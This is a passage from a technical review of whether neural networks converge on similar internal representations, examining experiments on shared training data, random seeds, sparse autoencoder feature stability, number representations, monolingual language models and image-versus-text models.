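Developers also copy each other's designs, and sometimes each other's weights. The clearest case in Jha and colleagues' table is GTE, Stella and E5, which come from different developers but have vectors that match without translation because all three models started from BERT. Anyone who compared only these three would find almost perfect convergence but learn very little from it about the world or about the text that the developers added later. Researchers therefore need to check where a model's starting weights came from before counting it as a separate case.

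The effect of sharing a design without sharing weights is harder to measure. Researchers sometimes stitch two models together, feeding the output of one model's early layers into the other's later layers. In stitching experiments summarized by IAIFI, an American institute for physics and AI, models of similar architectural lineage aligned better, though models from different families could also be aligned. The failed translation to FLAN-T5 may be another effect of design, but FLAN-T5's training task and data also differ.

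Released models nearly always differ in several ways. A Qwen model and a Llama model have different developers, vocabularies and data, but their designs and sources also overlap considerably, and much of that overlap is undocumented. The swaps in "Plato's Key" are good evidence that the similarity is real, since one model can use what another has learned. But the same result would follow if both models were trained on the same Wikipedia articles, if transformers tended to store facts in one particular way, or if any accurate account of the world had to connect France with Paris. Testing more pairs of the same kind would not separate these explanations.

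## Training runs that change one factor at a time

To separate these explanations, researchers need models that differ in only one respect, so they train their own. They change either the text or the learner and keep everything else the same. Training is expensive, so most of these models have a few hundred million parameters or fewer, compared with billions for most released models.

### Sharing more or fewer documents

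The most direct test of the same-documents claim is to vary how many documents two models share. Li, Vu and colleagues (2025) did this in *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models*. They trained pairs of small GPT-style models on either Shakespeare or TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories that OpenAI's models generated. They split each corpus into 80 equal blocks and distributed them so that the two models in a pair had a fraction α of their blocks in common. If each model gets 40 blocks, for example, an α of 0.5 means they share 20. They varied α from 0 to 1 without changing the models' design or the amount of text, and repeated the experiment with six seeds.

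CKA rose steadily as the two models shared more training text, whether measured on text from the training corpus or on WikiText, a set of Wikipedia articles that neither model was trained on. Image classifiers showed the same trend over ten seeds, with the overlap controlled separately for each class.

Sharing documents therefore seems to make models more alike, but if the same-documents claim is right, the similarity should also disappear when α is 0. Li and colleagues analyse how steeply CKA rises but don't discuss its value at that point. Their design comes close to testing the claim, because pairs with an α of 0 share no documents and pairs with an α of 1 share all of them, which gives an upper baseline as long as the two models have different seeds. But they did not calibrate CKA or score untrained models, so there is no lower baseline, and a high score at zero overlap could come from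 the width of the networks or from similarities in the test text. They cite earlier research in which models trained on separate sets of face images still had similar representations, which counts against the same-documents claim, at least for faces.

Two halves of Shakespeare also have the same author and the same verse, and since a block can end in the middle of a play, they share characters and plots. The experiment changes which passages two models share but not who wrote them, so it can't test the same-authors claim.

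The small corpora may also exaggerate the effect of sharing documents. A full training run processes at least 20 million tokens, but Shakespeare's complete works contain fewer than a million words, so a model trains on each line many times. Two models that memorise different lines could end up less alike than two that make a single pass through a large corpus.

### Separating the task from the data

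Huh and colleagues argue that models grow alike because they have to solve the same tasks. To test this, Li and colleagues treated predicting each kind of data, such as Shakespeare or computer code, as a separate task. They trained each language model on up to three corpora and varied how many the two models shared. CKA again rose with the number of shared corpora. But two models that both learn to predict Shakespeare also train on the same text. In next-token prediction, the text supplies both the input and the target, so researchers can't change this kind of task without changing the text.

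In image experiments, researchers can change what a network learns to predict without changing its input, because the labels are separate from the pictures. Li and colleagues built ColorShapeDigit800K, a set of pictures that can each be labelled by shape, digit or colour. They trained both networks in a pair on exactly the same pictures and changed only the labels.

| Labels the two networks learned | Classes per network |
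|---|---|
| One learned shapes, the other digits | 8 and 10 |
| Each learned two attributes, with one in common | 80 or 100 |
| Both learned shape, digit and colour | 800 |

CKA rose from each row to the next. Identical data therefore did not fully determine the networks' structure, which also depended on the task they were trained to do.

However, the labels also become more detailed from row to row. A network that only has to recognise shapes can discard colour, but a network with 800 classes has to retain every feature that distinguishes them. Two networks may be more alike because they both retain more of the picture, whether or not their tasks match. A useful control would be a pair of networks trained only to recognise shapes, since they would share a task without needing the extra detail.

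Li and colleagues also calculated the mutual information between overlap and CKA, which measures how much knowing one tells you about the other. It was 0.360 when they varied only the documents, 0.566 when they varied only the task, and 0.747 when they varied both. We can't conclude from these figures that tasks matter more than documents, because mutual information measures how reliably CKA follows overlap, not how much CKA rises. The figure for tasks also comes from one set of pictures and one network design, while the figure for documents is an average over classifiers, image-generating networks and language models.

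In two of the experiments that varied shared classes and shared pictures together, however, CKA on familiar images was higher when the classifiers had fewer classes in common. Li and colleagues suggest this happened because the features of classifiers with more shared classes were more spread out. But CKA ignores the overall scale of a model's vectors, so a wider spread can't be the whole explanation.

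### Adding a second language

In *Double Trouble*, Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026) studied whether learning another language changes how a model represents English concepts. For example, a model also trained on Chinese might place "wedding dress" closer to "red" and farther from "white". They trained 40 models, each with 310 million parameters and the same design, tokeniser and training schedule. The bilingual models were trained on English and one of eight other languages: Chinese, French, Persian, Dutch, Ukrainian, Bulgarian, Indonesian or German. The training text was the kind children hear and read, such as conversations with carers, children's books and film subtitles.

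For each pair of models, they fitted a Procrustes rotation on 3,000 common English words. They then located 1,000 other English concepts along 50 contrasts, such as white against red or individualism against collectivism. If x is a concept's vector and u is an arrow of length 1 pointing from one end of a contrast to the other, the concept's position on that contrast is x · u. The disagreement between models A and B is

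**D = average of |x_A · u_A − x_B · u_B|**

over the concepts and contrasts. Two English-only models with different seeds also disagree, so Mukherjee and colleagues subtracted the average disagreement between such models and reported the excess. An excess of zero would mean that the second language had no more effect than a new seed.

The comparison had four versions. In two of them, both models received 1,500 training steps of English, and the bilingual model received another 1,500 in its second language. In the other two, both models trained for 3,000 steps in total, so the bilingual model saw half as much English as the other model.

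| What the two models had in common | English documents | Median excess | As a share of seed disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of English | Same | 0.16 | 7% |
| Amount of English | Different | 0.18 | 8% |
| Total training | Same | 0.53 | 17% |
| Total training | Different | 0.32 | 10% |

The excess was positive in all 32 comparisons (four for each language), but it was small. English-only models with different seeds disagreed by 2.26 after 1,500 steps and by 3.20 after 3,000, so changing the seed had a much larger effect than adding a language. Mukherjee and colleagues trained each bilingual model with one seed, and the baseline comes from only three pairs of English-only models. We therefore can't tell whether the French model, for example, differs because of French or because of its seed.

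Longer training may also explain some of the excess. In the first two rows, the bilingual model trained for twice as long as the English-only model, but the baseline compares two models that both stopped at 1,500 steps. Disagreement between English-only models grew by almost 1 over the next 1,500 steps. If the disagreement between an English-only model at 1,500 steps and another at 3,000 were halfway between the two baselines, it would be about 2.7, more than the 2.4 that Mukherjee and colleagues found for the bilingual models. The last two rows avoid this problem, but there the bilingual model has read less English. Training a model for the extra steps on something other than a human language, such as computer code, would help to show whether the language itself is responsible.

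Mukherjee and colleagues also found little sign that culture causes the shift. They included 100 common physical words, such as names for parts of the body. If the model were learning the categories of the second language's speakers, these words should move less than words about religion, food or family. The physical words moved slightly more, with an average excess of 0.48 compared with 0.39 for the main concepts. The researchers conclude that the second language changes the model's representations in general, not specifically its cultural concepts.

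As a share of seed disagreement, the excess from the second language was about 14 per cent for the models' internal states and 11 per cent for their token embeddings, the vectors that enter the first layer. The raw excess was much larger for internal states (0.386) than for embeddings (0.014). D depends on the length of the vectors, and seeds also changed the embeddings far less, so most of the raw difference is one of scale.

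If sharing English documents made models alike, the rows with different documents should show more disagreement than the rows with the same documents. The median excess rose slightly in one case and fell in the other, and the researchers found no consistent effect across languages. This seems to conflict with the steady rise in CKA in the Duke study, but the two studies use different measures, and the effect of sharing may be larger in models trained on many passes over a small corpus.

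### The same text with different seeds

The other approach is to keep the text the same and change the model. The smallest such change is a new random seed. Gurnee and colleagues found that only about 1 to 4 per cent of GPT-2's neurons had close matches in four other copies of the model trained from different seeds. They call these neurons universal. In Pythia-160m, which has a different developer and training set, the share was 1.26 per cent.

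This method compares neurons directly, so the differences must come from the models themselves. The differences are also consistent, since a neuron's best correlation averaged only 0.049 higher in the most similar of the other four models than in the least similar. Neurons therefore tend to recur in all four of the other models or in none.

The most common kind of universal neuron activates for a particular word or word fragment, and 18 of the 26 letters each have their own universal neuron. Others respond to plurals, negation or places in Canada. Some respond only to a token's position in the text, so not everything that recurs comes from the content of the training data.

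Few individual neurons match across the models, but training seems to produce similar proportions of each type of neuron in each part of the network. Gurnee and colleagues examined how each neuron's output weights affect the prediction of the next token. After about the middle layer, neurons that raise the probability of a related set of tokens, such as years between 1700 and 2050, become increasingly common. Near the end, neurons that lower the probability of such a set become more common. All five medium-sized GPT-2 models showed this pattern, and so did Pythia models with 410 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

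### Seeds in the tool

Many researchers think features are a better unit of analysis than neurons, and they usually find features with sparse autoencoders. But a sparse autoencoder is also a neural network, trained from its own random seed. If autoencoders for two models find different features, the models may differ, or the autoencoders may have divided up the same activations in different ways.

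Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained two autoencoders on the same layer of a single copy of Pythia-160m, with the same data in the same order, and changed only the autoencoder's seed. They paired features across the two autoencoders and counted a pair as shared if the cosine similarity was at least 0.7 both between the directions that detect the features and between the directions that write them back. Only 42 per cent of the features were shared, and only 30 per cent for larger autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B. Each comparison used a single model, so differences between models can't explain the disagreement.

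Some of the unshared features were meaningful. One, which had no close counterpart in the other autoencoder, was active on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and an automatic test confirmed that this description predicted its activity well. With nine autoencoders, about 35 per cent of the features in each still appeared in none of the others.

Earlier work had found sparse autoencoders more reliable. For example, *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) reports that its training runs were robust to a change of seed. Paulo and Belrose attribute such findings to smaller autoencoders and to an older design that uses a penalty to limit active features. They also found more overlap between seeds with that design than with TopK, a newer one that keeps a fixed number of the strongest features for each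 token.

*How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026) found far less overlap. It counts two features as matching only if each is the other's nearest neighbour and their cosine similarity is at least 0.7. Between autoencoders trained on the same model, 2.7 per cent of features matched for Gemma 3 and 2.3 per cent for Llama. The stricter rule may not be the main reason for the low overlap, because in another study, matching features one to one gave almost the same matches as taking the nearest feature. Differences in autoencoder training may matter more, since Paulo and Belrose found that longer training increases the overlap.

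*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) explains much of the instability. The researchers trained 96 autoencoders on one layer of GPT-2 and recorded how often each feature reappeared in the other autoencoders. About 52 per cent of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95 per cent of the others, and about 10 per cent were unstable, reappearing in at most 5 per cent. The stable features carried most of the information the model used for prediction. Removing even four times as many unstable features affected its predictions much less. Unstable features were often active on punctuation or fragments of words.

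The unstable features also occupied much the same region of the activation space in every autoencoder. Individual features can fail to match even when the region is the same. Suppose one autoencoder describes a three-dimensional region with the directions (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), and another uses (2/3, 2/3, −1/3), (2/3, −1/3, 2/3) and (−1/3, 2/3, 2/3). No direction in one set has a cosine similarity above 0.67 with any direction in the other, so at a threshold of 0.7 the two share no features. But both sets describe every point in the region equally well.

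Gerasimov and colleagues confirmed on artificial data that this can happen. They created 100 features, 20 of which lay in a single plane. Their autoencoders recovered the other 80 almost perfectly with every seed, while the features in the plane reappeared only about a quarter of the time. They note that this result doesn't prove that every unstable feature in a real language model has the same cause.

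They also trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights. The share of stable features fell sharply, even though many features still had convincing automatic descriptions. Stability across seeds therefore helps distinguish the features of trained models from those of untrained models, which Heap and colleagues found to look just as interpretable.

Two features that match in direction may still affect the model's output differently. *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (2026) proposes reporting how many matched pairs also pass a test of their effects on the output. In DINOv2, an image model, more pairs passed in layer 11 than in layer 6.

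Autoencoders trained on the same model with different seeds learn partly different features, so any comparison of features across models needs that variation as a baseline. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that two autoencoders for the same model share 42 per cent of their features, and autoencoders for two different models share 35 per cent. The two models may then be almost as alike as this method can show. McCann used one autoencoder on several copies of Pythia, so his finding that it works after a rotation can't be an effect of different autoencoder seeds.

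### What language models learn about numbers

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied both the data and the learner, focusing on how models represent the numbers from 0 to 999. In many language models, the vectors for these numbers contain patterns that repeat every 2, 5 and 10 numbers. These patterns appear as spikes at those periods in a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves.

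A spike doesn't necessarily mean that a model has organised the numbers in a useful way, so Fu and colleagues also tested whether a linear probe could read a number's remainder after division by 2, 5 or 10 from its vector. The remainder after division by 2 shows whether a number is odd or even, and the remainder after division by 10 is its last digit.

These can differ. For example, suppose a model represents each number n by a single coordinate, (n mod 2) + B × ⌊n/2⌋. The first term is 0 for even numbers and 1 for odd ones, and the second increases by B each time n increases by 2.

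| Number | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate if B = 0.01 | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 1.01 | 0.02 | 1.02 |
| Coordinate if B = 10 | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |

In both rows, the odd numbers are on average 1 higher than the even numbers, so the spike at period 2 is the same size. In the first row, a cut at 0.5 separates odd from even. In the second, the two kinds alternate and no single cut can separate them. Fu and colleagues prove the general result. If Φ is the total power of the spikes for a given period and N is how many numbers there are, then

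**Φ / N = variance of the group averages**

where a group is all the numbers with the same remainder. A linear probe needs this variance to be above zero, but it also needs the numbers within each group to lie close enough together. However large the spikes, there are arrangements in which the probe does hardly better than chance.

Fu and colleagues found the spikes in every system trained on ordinary text, including Transformers such as Llama and DeepSeek, language models with other designs, and older word vectors such as GloVe. The spikes appeared even in a simple list of how often each number occurs in the training text, likely because writers prefer round numbers.

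The separable groups were much less universal. Fu and colleagues trained models of roughly 300 million parameters on 10 billion tokens of web text and changed one factor at a time. They scored the probes with Cohen's κ, which is 0 at chance and 100 for a perfect result. The table gives the scores for the last digit.

| Change to the training run | Last-digit score |
|---|---|
| None (a Transformer with the optimiser Muon) | 85 |
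| At most 8 numbers in view at once | 77 |
| Only 64 tokens of context | 72 |
| The optimiser AdamW instead of Muon | 72 |
| Only one number in view at once | 45 |
| Only 2 tokens of context | 41 |
| Numbers swapped with those of other documents | 29 |
| Numbers drawn at random, with the same overall frequencies | Chance |
| An LSTM, an older recurrent design, instead of a Transformer | Chance |

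The spikes survived all of these changes, even when random numbers removed any connection between a number and its surroundings. Separable groups required more information from the text, both from the words around each number and from other numbers nearby. This fits the theory of Karkada and colleagues, in which the geometry of a concept comes from many indirect associations. Fu and colleagues leave open whether months and weekdays show the same split between spikes and separable groups.

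The LSTM result bears most directly on the claim that text alone determines structure. The LSTM was trained on the same text as the Transformer and developed larger spikes, but a probe couldn't even determine whether a number was odd. Reducing the LSTM from 12 layers to 4 made no difference. Fu and colleagues then added residual connections, shortcuts that add a layer's input to its output, and the last-digit score rose from chance to 39. Two modern recurrent designs, Gated DeltaNet and Mamba-2, scored between 70 and 80. Muon gave better results than AdamW for the Transformer and Gated DeltaNet but slightly worse results for Mamba-2.

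Fu and colleagues also trained Transformers on nothing but addition problems. When the numbers had up to nine digits, models trained with either optimiser developed both the spikes and almost perfectly separable groups. This happens because the tokeniser cuts long numbers into chunks of three digits. To add the last chunks of 123,456 and 700,800, the model has to compute 456 + 800 = 1,256, write 256 and carry 1. Each chunk of the answer is therefore a remainder after division by 1,000, which is divisible by 2, 5 and 10.

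This pressure disappeared when every number and sum fitted into a single token. The spikes then varied with the optimiser and seed, and the probes stayed near chance. The periods also depended on the numeral system. Models that learned addition in base 15 developed groups for 3, 5 and 15 instead of 2, 5 and 10, while models that learned it in base 16 developed no separable groups for the periods tested.

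Separable groups can therefore develop without human prose, which weakens the sceptic's explanation for this one structure. But people chose the numeral system and the tokeniser, and those choices determined whether the groups appeared and which ones. A sceptic who holds the human-filter claim can cite these choices as the human contribution. We can make a specific prediction from them, which the base 15 experiment confirmed, but not from the mere fact that someone collected the data.

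### How far "text alone" holds

Training text alone doesn't determine individual neurons, since changing the random seed changes nearly all of them. The text may still influence what proportion of neurons do each kind of work, but the Transformer design could also explain those proportions, since every model compared used it.

The published percentages of shared features mostly reflect the autoencoders used to find them. For a better test, researchers could train several autoencoders on each of several model copies that differ only in seed. They would keep the features that are stable across each copy's autoencoders, then use a rotation to align the copies and look for those features in the others. If most of them reappeared, text and architecture together would be enough to determine the main features. Repeating the test with a different architecture would show how much the text contributes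 by itself.

Whether training text explains a model's geometry depends on which geometric structure is considered. Text alone accounts for the spikes in number representations, because they are present in the word counts before training. It doesn't account for the separable groups, because the LSTM did not develop them from the same text. The text also didn't fully determine where English concepts lie in Mukherjee and colleagues' models, since changing the seed moved them more than adding a second language did.

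These results also suggest why text can seem sufficient when researchers compare released models. Fu and colleagues found nearly perfect groups for 2, 5 and 10 in models with 124 million to 671 billion parameters. Nearly all modern language models have residual connections, which made much of the difference for the LSTM. If every model has the features that a structure needs, researchers can't tell from comparing them that those features were necessary.

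## Models that have read different languages

Models that were each trained on a different language offer a natural experiment on whether shared documents make models alike. A French model and a Chinese model have different training documents, vocabularies and weights, but people wrote the text for both. If shared documents explain the similarity between models, these two should have little in common. Released models can't test this if they were all trained on the same web pages. Adding a second language to an English model, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, doesn't test it either, because both models in each comparison were still trained on English.

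### Earlier comparisons

In 2013, researchers noticed that word vectors trained on different languages form similar shapes. A simple map fitted on a bilingual dictionary also matched words with translations that were not in the dictionary. In *Emerging Cross-lingual Structure in Pretrained Language Models*, Wu, Conneau and colleagues (2019) extended this to whole language models. They trained separate versions of BERT on English, French, German, Russian and Chinese, and fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair using 10,000 translated sentences. After the rotation, the nearest vector in the other model was often the sentence's translation. The models had higher CKA similarity scores with each other than with networks with random weights, but the scores were lower for more distant languages.

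*On the Cross-lingual Transferability of Monolingual Representations* (2019) adapted a model trained on one language to others by changing only how it represents words. The adapted model did about as well on standard tests as models trained on many languages together.

Wu and colleagues trained their single-language models on Wikipedia, whose language editions cover many of the same subjects. BERT also learns by filling in missing words, whereas most current language models predict the next word.

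### The Goldfish models

*Goldfish* (Chang, Arnett and colleagues, 2024) introduces more than 1,000 small language models covering 350 languages, each trained on a single language. The larger ones have 125 million parameters and use the GPT-2 architecture. Each model has its own tokeniser, so even a string that two languages share, such as "2012", has unrelated input vectors in their models.

The researchers also tried to give each language the same amount of content. Khmer, for example, needs about 3.9 times as many bytes as English to express the same thing, so a Khmer model gets 3.9 times as many. The largest training sets hold the equivalent of 1,000 MB of English, or about 200 million tokens, which each model reads ten times.

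In *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training*, Zhou, Salhan and colleagues (2026) used these models for the most thorough test so far. They asked whether the models' representations are similar, whether a rotation can convert one model's representations into another's, and whether the receiving model can use the converted representations.

### Similarity between 36 pairs of languages

Zhou and colleagues formed 36 pairs from the models for English, Chinese, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi, French, Russian, German and Japanese. They ran translated sentences from FLORES, a standard translation test set, through both models in each pair. To get one vector per sentence, they averaged the vectors of its tokens, giving more weight to later tokens because the model has read more of the sentence by then.

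In the last layer, the average CKA was 0.78 when each sentence was paired with its translation and 0.17 when the researchers shuffled the pairs. The averages from the full table in their appendix are about 0.80 and 0.24. They shuffled only once per pair of languages, but if we use the shuffled score as the threshold in Gröger and colleagues' formula, both sets of figures give a corrected similarity of about 0.74, so width alone doesn't explain the result.

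Similarity rose steadily as the training text grew from 5 MB to 1,000 MB. The models trained on 100 MB or more were also larger than those trained on 5 or 10 MB, but similarity also rose with more text among models of the same size. Zhou and colleagues did not score untrained models. The rise among same-size models partly makes up for this, because the network's design and the test sentences stayed the same as the training text grew.

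The English model trained on 1,000 MB of text was more similar to the English model trained on 100 MB than to any of the models trained on 100 MB of another language. Sharing a language, or documents in that language, therefore makes models more similar. The comparison can't separate these two effects, because both English training sets are samples from one collection.

The Goldfish models share a design, so Zhou and colleagues repeated the test on five models of about a billion parameters from different groups, one each trained on English, Chinese, Portuguese, Polish and Italian. The average CKA was 0.71 for translations and 0.18 for shuffled pairs. The models differ in size and design details, but all are transformers. The Polish model has the architecture of Qwen2.5, a multilingual model. If it also started from Qwen's weights, it isn't strictly monolingual. But the four pairs of models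 that include it are the least similar of the ten, and leaving them out would raise the average for translations to 0.76.

### Finding a translation with a rotation

Zhou and colleagues next fitted a Procrustes rotation for each pair of Goldfish models on about 4,000 translated sentences and tested it on about 1,000 others. The vector nearest to the rotated sentence was its correct translation 88.7 per cent of the time, compared with 0.2 per cent without the rotation. Adding the 4,000 fitting sentences to the candidates reduced accuracy to 77.5 per cent. Even with these extra candidates, accuracy was higher in the middle layers, at about 98 per cent from English to French or Chinese and 92 per cent from English to Arabic.

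Maps that could also stretch the space came closer to the target vectors on average but found the right translation less often, about 81 per cent of the time. Zhou and colleagues suggest this is because the search compares the angles between sentence vectors, which only a rotation preserves.

The match is far from exact. In the middle layers, the error left after the rotation is 79 to 93 per cent as large as the target vectors. About 70 per cent of the squared error lies outside the 50 directions in which the target model's sentences vary most. The models therefore share mainly the broad arrangement of sentences and differ in many finer details. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the target model may not use the directions where the error lies, but they haven't tested this.

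### Moving a fact from English to German

The third step resembles the key swaps in "Plato's Key", but uses models that have read different languages. Zhou and colleagues gave the English model a prompt such as "The capital of Japan is" and recorded its activations at "Japan". They rotated these activations, using the rotations they had already fitted on whole sentences, and inserted them into the German model at "Frankreich" in "Die Hauptstadt von Frankreich ist". They counted the transfer as a success if it raised the probability the German model gave to the German name for Tokyo.

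The 30 countries form 870 ordered pairs of different countries. Transfers from English succeeded in 66 to 85 per cent of these pairs, depending on whether the receiving model was French, German, Spanish, Japanese or Chinese. As a ceiling, giving the receiving model its own activations for the other country succeeded in 76 to 98 per cent. Random activations succeeded about half the time, and English activations without the rotation succeeded even less often.

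For each language, the researchers started the replacement at the layer that gave the best results. We can estimate how much this helped from a second experiment, in which they always started at layer 2. English-to-German transfers of capitals then succeeded 80 per cent of the time instead of 85. The second experiment also covered six other kinds of fact.

| Fact transferred from English to German | Pairs | German model's own state | Rotated English state | Random state |
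|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital of a country | 870 | 98% | 80% | 49% |
| Country of a city | 870 | 96% | 75% | 43% |
| Continent of a country | 398 | 88% | 53% | 5% |
| City of a landmark | 450 | 77% | 61% | 39% |
| Author of a work | 132 | 55% | 47% | 17% |
| Composer of a work | 56 | 75% | 79% | 64% |
| Inventor of an invention | 56 | 55% | 70% | 39% |

The rotated state did better than the random one for every kind of fact, though for composers the difference could be due to chance. The random state's success rate varied from 5 to 64 per cent, so 50 per cent isn't a reliable chance level.

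The bigger weakness is that a transfer can count as a success without changing the model's answer. Suppose the German model gives Paris a probability of 0.60 and Tokyo 0.001, and the transfer changes these to 0.55 and 0.002. The model would still answer "Paris", but the transfer would count as a success. "Plato's Key" counted a transfer as a success only if the receiving model output the new answer.

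A transfer could even succeed without carrying any information about Japan. If the inserted state only indicated that the country was not France, Paris would become less likely and every other capital might become more likely, including Tokyo. A random state doesn't control for this, because it may not represent a country at all. A better control would insert the rotated state for a third country, such as Brazil, and check that Tokyo's probability rises less than it does with Japan's state. Zhou and colleagues say they left out maps that can stretch because those maps failed a similar check, whether the new capital's probability rose more than the original's. They don't report how the rotation did on this check. Their experiment is good evidence that something useful survives the transfer, but weaker evidence that the country's identity does.

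There is also some evidence that models trained on different languages develop similar mechanisms. *The Same But Different* (2024) compared how an English GPT-2 and a Chinese model of the same design complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to", where the answer is "Mary". The two models used largely the same circuit, although each had a component that the other lacked. Zhou and Salhan (2025), in *Extended Abstract for "Linguistic Universals"*, proposed comparing the sparse autoencoder features of monolingual models, but gave no results.

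### What a sentence shares with its translation

A sentence and its translation usually contain the same names and numerals, and long sentences tend to have long translations. Shuffling the pairs removes these matches along with the match in meaning, so the gap between 0.78 and 0.17 doesn't show that meaning is responsible.

Two English sentences that both mention Paris share a token, and so do their French translations. Even untrained models would probably place the sentences in each pair fairly close together, for the reason Cui and colleagues gave for images. To measure this effect, researchers would need to run the sentences and their translations through untrained models. They could also replace names and numerals with placeholders and compare only sentences of similar length.

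Zhou and colleagues compared individual words with their translations, which makes sentence length less important. The CKA was much lower, at 0.38, but still well above the 0.03 for shuffled words. Some of this similarity may come from position, since a word and its translation often appear at similar points in their sentences. The capitals experiment is harder to explain this way, because the prompts in each language differ only in the name of the country.

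Using translations also limits the comparison, because a sentence enters the test set only if someone could express it in both languages. The test therefore mostly covers content on which the languages agree. A Russian model could separate *goluboy* (light blue) from *siniy* (dark blue) more sharply than an English model separates the two shades, and the score would hardly change. The same-authors claim predicts differences of this kind, which Zhou and colleagues' tests were not designed to detect.

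### Shared subjects and translated documents

A model trained on French may have learned from English if its training set contained some English text. Zhou and colleagues checked 5,000 lines from each of the nine collections with a program that identifies languages. At most 0.1 per cent of the lines from the eight non-English collections were in English. In a training set of 1,000 MB, that would be about 1 MB, which seems too little to explain the similarity. They did not check the training data of the five larger models.

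It also can't detect translations. A French translation of an English article counts as French, so two models can read nearly the same content in different languages. Chang and colleagues' sources include Bible translations and Tatoeba, a collection of translated sentences. For languages that were still short of 1,000 MB, they added text from OPUS, a collection of translated documents. Tatoeba and OPUS are two of the four test sets that Zhou and colleagues used, so the models may have seen some of those sentences in training. FLORES is safer because Chang and colleagues kept it out of the training text. For 98 per cent of the languages they checked, they found fewer than 10 traces of its 2,000 or so sentences.

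Even without translations, people write about many of the same things in every language, such as football, elections and the weather. Wu and colleagues tested how much similar subject matter helps, though in models trained on two languages at once. They kept Wikipedia for English but replaced it with general web pages for the other language. When a model learned a task in English and was tested in the other language, this change lowered its score by only 1.4 points for judging whether one sentence follows from another and 2.5 for parsing grammar. The score for recognising names fell by 6.2 points, possibly because most of that test came from Wikipedia. Closely matched subjects therefore don't seem essential, but general web pages still cover much of what Wikipedia covers.

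### Why grammar predicts similarity

Some pairs of languages produce more similar models than others. Zhou and colleagues report CKA similarity scores of 0.82 for English and German and 0.64 for Chinese and Arabic, though their appendix gives 0.85 and 0.77 for the same pairs. They tested several measures of the distance between languages, and the best predictor of similarity was syntactic distance, or how much two languages differ in features of their grammar. The correlation was −0.64, so models tended to be less alike when their languages' grammars differed more. Models that predicted text better were also more alike.

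If models represented only the world that the text describes, the grammar of the text should make no difference. The correlation suggests that it does, which supports the sceptic's view. But it doesn't show that grammar itself is the cause. Languages with similar grammars often have a common ancestor and speakers who live near each other, read each other's books and translate each other's news. The 36 pairs also come from only nine languages, so they are not independent observations.

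*A theory of platonic representations in language models* provides cleaner evidence from artificial languages. The researchers generated sentences using four levels of rules. Two languages shared the upper levels, which stood for meaning, but used different symbols and rules at the lower levels, which stood for vocabulary and grammar. The researchers trained a separate transformer on each language and compared how the two models represented translated sentences. The representations were similar, especially in the middle layers, and became less similar as more levels differed.

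These languages don't describe a world. The models became similar because the same hidden rules produced both sets of sentences, even though the two sets had no words in common. In natural languages, such shared rules could come from the world, from the way people think, or from both, and the similarity between models would look much the same in each case.

### Shared documents and shared authors

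These results count heavily against the claim that models are similar because they were trained on the same documents, since monolingual models remain similar for every pair of languages tested. The similarity also appears in models from five separate groups, and between English and languages such as Swahili and Amharic, which have far less text that could have been translated to or from English. This makes it less likely that translated documents are responsible. Researchers could test this directly by training new models on text with all known translations removed.

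The same-authors claim is compatible with similarity between models trained on different languages, because it predicts that models will be similar wherever speakers share categories. *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space* (2025) found similar structure in separate English, Chinese and French versions of BERT. It also used the models' representations to predict brain activity in native speakers of the three languages as they listened to the same story, and concluded that the speakers' brains partly share these representations too. If people who speak different languages organise concepts in similar ways, their writing could give models a similar structure even without shared documents.

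Countries and capitals exist only where people organise themselves that way, so the facts that Zhou and colleagues transferred don't help to decide whether models' similar structure comes from the world or from the people who write about it.

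## Models trained on images compared with models trained on text

Models trained on different languages all learn from human writing, but an image model trained without captions does not. Comparing an image model of this kind with a language model therefore tests whether similar structure comes from text having human authors, as well as whether it comes from training on the same documents.

### Image models with and without text

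OpenAI trained CLIP on 400 million captioned images to give each image a vector close to its caption's, so human text directly shaped the model's representations. Meta trained DINOv2 on images alone, teaching it to give different crops of the same photograph similar vectors. The relevant comparisons are therefore between language models and image models like DINOv2.

Even images without captions can contain writing, for example on road signs and packaging. Gjølbye, Mason and colleagues (2026), in *Vision Transformers Learn Word Meaning from Images Alone*, tested whether image models learn from it. They printed about 1,500 words on photographs and checked which words a model represented similarly. In the two largest versions of DINOv3, the successor to DINOv2, a country's capital was among the ten nearest words for 60 per cent of countries. In the three DINOv2 models they tested, this was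 true for at most one country in 60. DINOv2 therefore seems to have learned almost nothing about what written words mean. Results with DINOv3 need more caution, although the figure was only 12 per cent for a smaller version that researchers often use.

### The 2024 experiment

Huh and colleagues ran 1,024 Wikipedia images through image models and their captions through language models. The nearest-neighbour score rose roughly linearly as the language models got better at predicting text, and better image models also agreed more with the language models. CLIP scored higher than models trained only on images, as expected given that it was trained on images paired with text. Even the best score, 0.16, means that an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours.

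Two untrained language models can look alike just because both preserve similarities in wording, but this can't explain a similarity between an image model and a language model. In *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, Balestriero and LeCun (2026) compared an untrained text model with a trained image model and got a chance-level score of 0.010. A score above chance is therefore good evidence that both models have learned something in common. Since the image model had no text to learn from, the same-authors claim can't explain all of the similarity between models.

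### Millions of images

An image's nearest neighbour among 1,024 others may not be very similar to it. *Back into Plato's Cave*, by Koepke and colleagues, gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, an image model and a language model may both pick the only other car. In a large one, the image model can find a car in the same pose, while the language model can find a caption that names the same make.

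To test this, the researchers kept the 1,024 Wikipedia images as queries but searched for their neighbours in much larger collections. With DINOv2 and a three-billion-parameter language model, the score for ten neighbours fell from 0.135 among 1,024 images to 0.008 among 15 million. The score for the single nearest neighbour fell from 0.058 to 0.001.

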